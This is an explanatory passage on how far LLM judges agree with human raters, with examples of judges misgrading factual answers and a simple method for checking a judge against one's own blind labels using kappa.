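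How well LLM judges agree with people depends on the difficulty of the case. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, LLM judges usually agreed with graduate students on short, clear-cut pairs, but not on the few personalised ones. Judges can also lack the knowledge to assess an answer. In an example from Dunlap and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini compared two answers about which way a parabola opens and rated Llama's wrong answer as technically more accurate than GPT-4's correct one. LLM judges are therefore more reliable at judging whether an answer contains a joke than whether it is true.

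Anthropic advises researchers to read a sample of transcripts themselves before relying on the judge's scores. A user with a few dozen saved pairs of answers can do the same in an evening. She marks which answer in each pair is "colder" without looking at the model names, has the judge compare each pair in both orders, and calculates kappa between her choices and the judge's. If kappa is low, the judge's verdicts may not reflect what she means by "cold", and collecting more of them would not help her determine whether the new model has the fault she noticed.
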